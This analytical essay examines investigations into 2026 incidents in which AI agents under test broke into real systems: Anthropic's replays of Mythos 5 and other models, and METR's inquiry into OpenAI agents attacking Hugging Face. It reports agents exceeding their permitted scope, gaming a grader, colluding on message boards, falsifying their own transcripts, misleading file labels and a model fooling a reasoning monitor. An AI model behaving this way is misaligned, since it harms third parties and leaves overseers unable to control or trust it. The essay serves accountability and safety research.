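| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
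| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems it could touch | 90% stopped if the reminder came immediately before, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and none without it |
| Research model | Nothing: restarted it where it had originally stopped | 5.5% stopped within 10 turns |
| Research model | Inserted a thought that the target was real | All stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a real business | 67% still engaged with it, compared with 69% before |
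| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | 23% still engaged with it, nearly all just reading |

The July explanation was that the false instruction made the models believe everything was simulated, and that this belief led them to attack. The replays tested whether the belief led to the attacks, and the result was different for each model.

Mythos 5 attacked no less often once it was writing that the target might be real, which suggests that thinking nothing was real was not its only reason for attacking. But the flat statement did stop it from using its original route, so belief mattered once there was no room for doubt. "Recklessness" seems a fair name for this, because the model went ahead despite a substantial chance of real harm.

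Opus 4.7 correctly treated the company as real and assumed that it had permission, so a belief that it was in a simulation does not explain its behavior. The published percentages are all multiples of one forty-eighth, which suggests 48 replays of each version. If so, the business record changed the outcome in one replay, lowering the count from 33 to 32, while the notice forbidding access lowered it to 11.

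The research model fits the July explanation best, since its conduct depended heavily on whether it thought the target was real. In July, Anthropic had also cited this model's decision to stop as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but the replays undermined that inference. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 turns, it would have needed about 120 more turns to reach an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued for much longer. Its decision to stop in one run was therefore weak evidence of better behavior, just as one clean rerun is weak evidence that a rare fault is absent.

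Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these replays as evidence of cause. They start partway through, so a model may continue a course of action simply because it is already in the record. The reminder's effect wore off after three turns, which suggests that this happens. Anthropic therefore also built simulated tests that began from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. But an automated tester was pushing the models to misbehave, and a model that concluded it was in a simulation would have been correct.

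Anthropic does not describe an obvious replay, one that removes the false statement about the internet from the original instructions. Anthropic had written that statement, and the replay would have measured how much it contributed.

### Two but-for causes

Anthropic wrote in September that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed off as intended. This doesn't need an experiment to confirm it, since a model without a connection can't break into anyone's system. The misconfiguration was therefore a but-for cause, but it didn't make an attack likely. The first search, of runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, found attacks in about one in 23,500.

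The model was a but-for cause too if a different model would have held back in the same position. Anthropic gave other models the record of the Mythos 5 run, up to the point where it committed itself to its plan, and sampled their next step. Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 15%. (This experiment measured the outcome differently from the one that gave 45%.) The reasoning from the Bendectin litigation gives the share of Mythos 5's harmful choices that the newer model would have avoided:

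(77 − 15) / 77 = 81%

The same calculation gives 90% for a reminder placed just before the step and 100% for closing the connection. These shares total far more than 100% because, as with the causes of the Tesla crashes, any one of the changes could have prevented the same attack.

The 81% figure is rough, because Mythos 5.1 was reacting to choices it hadn't made and might never have reached that point. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 5 always held back on the Mythos 5 record but almost always went ahead on the research model's record.

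Some faults in the setup were Anthropic's rather than Irregular's. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but an error in Anthropic's harness prevented it from doing so. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and gave the model a way to abandon the task, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The lack of a way to abandon the task may have been another but-for cause.

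### What each diagnosis would fix

If the test setup is to blame, the remedy is to fix the tests. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it was testing. Anthropic asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed, confirm that each task could be solved, and monitor runs in real time. It also advised them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false.

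These are good measures, but they protect only the tests. A model that explains away inconvenient evidence will also do so for customers, many of whom connect it to live systems. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the cyber safeguards on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But it also simulated coding jobs unrelated to security that no model could finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

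Blaming the model led Anthropic to make changes it would have had little reason to make under its July diagnosis. It added pre-release tests in which the task has no legitimate solution, and it is expanding training that rewards a model for accepting failure. It also started to improve the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had fooled.

Anthropic's first explanation persisted in the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September findings but said the "cause was not a model deciding to break out". It added that the environment had accidentally lied to the model, "and the model believed it". The first statement is true, since the connection was already open. The second repeats a claim about the model's beliefs that Anthropic had just retracted.

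### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August, blames internet access controls and a company name that its engineers chose for one scenario without noticing that it matched a real web domain. Irregular wrote that the episode did not reveal "anything particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". It reasoned that the real site was poorly protected, so most leading models could have broken into it. This argument addresses what models can do but does not explain why some of them did it.

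Irregular sells sealed test environments, so its admission about the setup was against its interest, but its defense of the models deserves less weight because their makers are its customers. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that in November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was still describing the problem as a configuration mistake.

Other companies' experience gives Irregular's account some support. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta had also breached real systems in Irregular's tests, and OpenAI too blamed a "testing-environment misconfiguration". When models from four companies fail in one firm's environment, the environment is part of the cause. But Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations,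 so the environment can't be the only cause.

Irregular says the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic says none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts could be true, since giving an address doesn't forbid looking elsewhere. Reading the instructions would settle the question, but Anthropic has published only the Mythos 5 transcript, which comes from a different scenario.

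Outside experts criticized Irregular's post. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found three explanations in the post for the matching name: staff made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to notice, or the domain possibly appeared after the test was written. The first two can both be true, but the third conflicts with them because a check can't miss a domain that doesn't exist yet. Woodward also complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

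### How much the revision is worth

Anthropic's September explanation deserves much more weight than its July one. Anthropic identified faults in models it sells, and it published several results that it would have dropped if it were choosing only favorable tests. The 5.5% figure undercut Anthropic's earlier claim, and Opus 5's poor showing on one transcript reflected badly on a new product. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the model's reasoning.

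Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released the other version, which lacked this training, because employees found it more usable. In its most damaging admission, the company now says that leaving out the training was a mistake that probably made the model worse.

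Anthropic supported this by repeating part of the training, starting from a version of the model saved midway and adding more exercises of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the retrained model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This is good evidence that such training helps, but weaker evidence about the original decision, because the new exercises were broader than the early ones that Anthropic had left out. The company says it found no single root cause.

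There are also reasons for caution. Anthropic chose which factors to change, held nearly all the data and used its own models as graders, though it says it designed the graders and read the outputs they flagged. It published no plan in advance, so outsiders cannot tell which other tests it ran. The admission was also less voluntary than it looks, because the UK institute had already reported similar conduct by the same model and METR was about to read the transcripts. Anthropic therefore stood to gain by correcting itself before somebody else did.

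The September report also contains claims that serve Anthropic's interests. It says that the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment and that Anthropic's latest models behave better. Admitting to faults in Mythos 5 hurts Anthropic less when Mythos 5.1 can replace it. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash similarly promoted its repaired software. Anthropic also wants governments and companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, and it cites the difficulty of testing models as a reason. These claims aren't statements against interest, so the test results alone must support them.

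Anthropic corrected two details the next day. The malicious package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighboring system, not several. Both errors had made the incidents look worse, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not deliberately playing them down.

### METR's investigation

After OpenAI's disclosure, METR had called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its own incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered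 necessary.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on November 4. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, but the period could be extended, so the delay is not evidence of a dispute. METR's other publications on Anthropic that autumn covered different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the second. In its announcement about the incidents, Anthropic did not say whether it could also redact evidence about them.

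The announcement also left unclear whether METR can run the models. Anthropic had mentioned giving it that access in July, but the September summary lists only transcripts and employees as examples of METR's access. Transcripts would be enough for METR to check whether Anthropic had read the models' reasoning fairly. METR would need the models themselves to repeat the replays with its own graders and to run the missing replay, in which the false statement about the internet is deleted.

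## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: outside investigators on the company's terms

METR had already investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents before it turned to Anthropic's incidents. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, called ExploitGym, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but about 700 of them joined the attack.

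Explanations have come from OpenAI, METR and a Princeton University report. All three accept that the agents did something OpenAI had not intended. They disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face, and about whether investigators should start with the agents' behavior or with OpenAI's managers.

### What the agents were looking for

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret called a flag. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, and that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". On this account, the agents were cheating on the test by stealing the answers.

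OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that its models were responsible for the incident. Its explanation that they were obsessed with one test deserves less weight, because that is among the less alarming motives a model could have. OpenAI also used the announcement to advertise the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

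METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and reached a different conclusion about the motive. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had found a shortcut to the flags within hours. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would check whether they had used the flaw specified in their task. For many of them, that flaw couldn't be used to get the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

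METR's numbers for this come from an AI tool that analyzed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The tool classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. That gap is too large to be sampling error. But the tool also detected some interest in the grader in 97 of the agents and some interest in solutions or records in 89, so the gap depends almost entirely on how it ranked the two motives. METR did not have time to check those rankings closely.

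Better support came from OpenAI itself. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published on the same day as METR's report, says most of the agents already had the correct flag. An agent that has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI also reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This is good evidence that hopeless tasks contributed to the attack, but it doesn't help identify the motive, because an agent that can't solve its task has reason to look for either the answer or a way around the grader.

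The agents were also wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so, as OpenAI put it, "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score." If they had known this, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. That would still have been cheating, but Hugging Face might never have been broken into. The false belief may therefore have been a but-for cause of the break-in, and hiding the answers better would not have corrected it.

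Investigators could test this with a replay in which they tell the agents how the grader works. METR couldn't run one because OpenAI had cut off access to the unreleased internal model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

Some outside experts had suggested that the models simply followed their instructions too zealously. But the instructions limited the agents to the specified flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail, which is evidence against that explanation. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models were gaming the grader instead. It cites experiments in which OpenAI models trained mainly for capability became more likely to side with a grader against the user or developer, but concedes that these don't prove what happened in July.

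### The agents' behavior and the managers' decisions

By August OpenAI was giving a much fuller explanation than it had in July. It named four patterns in the models' behavior, and admitted that its training had encouraged some of this: cheating for rewards, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one case an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a reward for succeeding.

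OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. It had not given the agents the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, which it found can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It had not applied the software that monitors models' written reasoning either. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

These are statements against interest, because they mean OpenAI had protections and didn't use them. They also make those protections look very good. The claim about the monitor has some of the weaknesses of Mobileye's demonstration after the Uber crash. OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitoring in its investigation. It doesn't say whether the current monitor benefited too, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

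An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In its technical report, OpenAI says a security tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

The Princeton report *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) puts decisions like this one at the center of its explanation. It rejects the word "rogue" because a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", and it warns that investigators who start with the model's behavior "risk building the company's defense for it".

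They describe a 64-day series of failures. On May 26 an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The June 27 alert followed, and on July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. It made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that its models were responsible for the break-in, but didn't find the last version of a research model still running until July 29.

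Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, so OpenAI can hardly dispute it. The last date is awkward for the company because it had announced on July 28 that it had deactivated the main model. However, the version found the next day may have belonged to a different model.

Nguyen and colleagues make one significant mistake. They write that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board that responders noticed in June, but those are METR's figures for a later board, which the agents set up on July 8 after OpenAI had wiped the earlier one. The error makes the June warning look much bigger than the evidence shows, which helps their argument.

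Nguyen and Meyer have an interest of their own. Both were chief technologists at federal consumer protection agencies, and blaming management gives such agencies somebody to hold responsible. Similar claims had reached the press by September 18, when *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) covered a report that attributed the incident to human error. Neither the headline nor the article's summary identifies the report's authors or funders, so someone who reads only those can't tell who gains from its conclusion.

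The restart on July 7 was clearly a but-for cause. METR's records show that the agents that attacked Hugging Face began running that evening or later, so they would not have existed if the tests had stayed closed. That doesn't settle whether restarting was careless. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, and it says the leaders handling the response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

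But the models mattered too, as a rough comparison suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, powered about 10% of the agents on the main message board but only about 5% of the attackers. That works out to roughly 30% of its agents on the board joining the attack, compared with about 60% for the internal model. The same managers and the same test produced both figures, so management decisions about the test can't explain the whole difference. (The internal model's agents may have had more time or larger budgets.)

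Nguyen and colleagues could correctly reply that OpenAI decided how to train the internal model. That is a good reason to ask who approved the training, but investigators would still have to study the model's behavior to find out what the training did.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on July 29. Five days earlier, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was under pressure to say more. METR sent two people and Redwood sent one. They expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six.

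METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It used the credits for the investigation and nobody profited from them personally, so they are less worrying than a payment of that size. But METR needed them to read the records in the time available, and OpenAI controlled the supply.

METR had set out what a proper investigation would need only the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes that proposal, which asked for much more than METR got:

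| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main internal model |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the activity on the main message board from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
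| A judgment on whether the company's fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The agreement limited METR to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior. METR answered that it had. That seems right, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

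The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes from METR's review. METR could therefore report that the test was partly to blame, but not whether OpenAI's training or supervision was too. Even if every answer in the report were correct, the report would still cover the test's faults more fully than OpenAI's. Drug companies can get similarly one-sided results by choosing what to compare a drug with.

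OpenAI also chose the dates. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records METR saw were from July 7 or later. That left out the first message boards in May, most of the missed warnings in the Princeton timeline, and the week after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

### Redactions and the next invitation

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

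One useful protection was that METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. METR stated that OpenAI had not. If OpenAI had wanted to hide something important, it would have had to accept a public warning saying so. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

In a footnote, METR describes an influence that is harder to guard against. It knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and it says this concern "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions. It stands by its substantive claims. Because METR's work depends on readers trusting its independence, the footnote is a statement against interest and strong evidence that the pressure was real.

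METR did better than the experts in Murrie's experiment because it noticed the pressure, but readers still can't tell which sentences it softened. METR also had a practical reason to care about future invitations. Anthropic announced its own agreement with METR two weeks after the OpenAI report came out.

The arrangement almost reverses the NTSB's party system. OpenAI chose the scope, and METR's only sanctions were to complain publicly or withdraw.

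### What two days would have missed

OpenAI first gave METR about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, METR took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

METR was willing to publish anyway, with a clear warning about the gap. OpenAI instead invited it back for a third visit and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time METR linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, so it is unlikely that much more than 5% of messages came from missing agents.

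The extra records changed the findings. METR did not learn until its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found falsified parts in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader rather than people.

This is a new problem for investigators, because a fingerprint examiner can misread a print, but the print doesn't change in response to the investigation. METR found no larger falsifications, but this is limited reassurance because a successful one would be hard to detect. Its better argument is that if the agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgeries, it should have found some moderately skilled attempts, and it found none.

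The fuller records also show how rarely the agents refused to take part. OpenAI's August post quotes several that did refuse, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. In all the transcripts, it found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. OpenAI's quotations are real, but a reader who saw only those would think refusal was much more common than it was.

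An early outside judgment held up only partly. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported the researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. METR did find deception, including misleading labels on malicious files at Hugging Face, but it found very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

### AI tools as investigators

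Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search the records and summarize the results. The copies produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analyst describing this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the description may have made it sound *too* worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved.

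METR found no clear case of its analysts lying but could not rule it out. It also worried that reading about agents helping each other might encourage an analyst to help them too.

METR suspected that its analysts were too generous about deception, so its finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is one of the weaker ones. Its finding that agents knew Hugging Face was off limits goes against that bias, so it is easier to believe. The agents' own words also support it, although METR checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

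METR had no measured error rate for most of these searches. It could have measured one by planting known examples of deception among the transcripts. Repeating the most important searches with another company's model would also have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was protecting copies of itself. METR had little time for either check.

The agreement between METR's report and OpenAI's is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two were not fully independent. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered both on the day they came out. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had read METR's drafts and says that METR's work informed its own analysis. Both reports also relied on OpenAI's records. The FBI's second opinions on Mayfield's fingerprint were not fully independent either.

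### Is limited access better than none?

Critics say that these terms let OpenAI take credit for an independent investigation without undergoing one. OpenAI could choose the subject, cut the text and decide whether to invite anyone next time. In a letter citing a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested.

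OpenAI had already used the report in answering a member of Congress. Representative Greg Casar, who was asking about negligence, had requested the company's logs. OpenAI's reply pointed to its own publications and to the investigation by METR and Redwood, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards. According to Casar's office, the reply did not include the logs.

The same exchange supports METR's argument that bringing in outside researchers early is valuable, and that companies will stop doing so if the experience is too painful. METR got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts by asking from inside, whereas Casar's request from outside produced no logs. Without METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how many agents joined the attack, and might not have learned that some had falsified their records.

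The agreement excluded questions that METR had wanted to answer, including whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. Evidence relevant to that question soon emerged. Blumenthal's letter describes researchers finding nearly 20,000 posts, made over a period of weeks, on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

Critics can also misuse a careful report. Blumenthal's letter cites METR for the claim that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to avoid detection, but the cited passage describes agents giving up their own chances on the test to learn about the grader. Blumenthal was promoting his own AI auditing bill in the same letter, and the decoy version makes a better argument for it.

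METR's record elsewhere suggests that investigators don't always agree with a company that gives them access. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report using non-public material from the company, and still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But when a company redacts a METR assessment as heavily as Anthropic redacted the one from October, readers can't check the reasoning and have to take the conclusion on METR's authority.

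On balance, METR was right to accept OpenAI's terms, because it disclosed them. Its report is good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July and reasonable evidence about why. It is not evidence about whether OpenAI supervised the agents properly, and OpenAI should not have offered it to Congress as if it were.

### Audits and compulsory powers

Grading investigations could help stop companies from making too much of limited ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. METR's six-day investigation would fall near the bottom. A published grade would let readers see that without studying the footnotes, though someone other than the company would have to assign it.

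Grades don't give investigators the power to demand evidence, but several official inquiries already have it. Nguyen and colleagues list the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida among those looking into the incident. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads the Senate inquiry, gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

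Officials can ask about subjects OpenAI kept from METR, such as who decided to restart the tests. But they have political interests and may lack the staff to interpret a thousand transcripts. An inquiry could therefore learn more from the records by hiring people with METR's skills and protecting them from both the company and the politicians.

New laws could make outside scrutiny routine. Blumenthal says his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent auditing. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight*, the campaign group Public Citizen asks Congress for mandatory incident reports and independent safety evaluations. California's legislature has been considering SB 813, which would create a framework for independent verification organizations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident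 and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

If such laws call verifiers "independent" but let companies choose and pay them, the verifiers will have the same reason to please the companies as any hired expert has to please a client. An agency could avoid much of this problem by assigning the verifier and collecting the fee from the company. Companies would reasonably worry about trade secrets, but the OpenAI investigation suggests that this risk is manageable. METR worked on OpenAI's premises and published 91 pages without revealing the details OpenAI wanted to protect.

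### Records that survive the incident

Legal powers are of little use if the company hasn't kept the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025) want companies to keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it could use, and to give these to investigators on request.

OpenAI's records fell short of this because the transcripts did not show when each action took place. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times quickly enough, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to look up the time. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds, but one was wrong by about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent appear to have joined the attack before anybody asked it to.

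Given the falsified transcripts, companies should also keep a copy of the logs where the agents can't reach it, so that an investigator can compare the two versions.

Evidence about motive may also become scarcer. METR learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly by reading their written reasoning. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, which it released a week after METR's report, was "less monitorable". Safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, warned that technical changes in Astra could make such an investigation harder to repeat, according to the letter.

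Without readable reasoning, investigators would have to rely more on replays, which require the original model. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model behind most of the attack, but did not say it had deleted it. Someone with legal authority to demand access may therefore still be able to run the model again, this time telling the agents that the grader checks only the flag.
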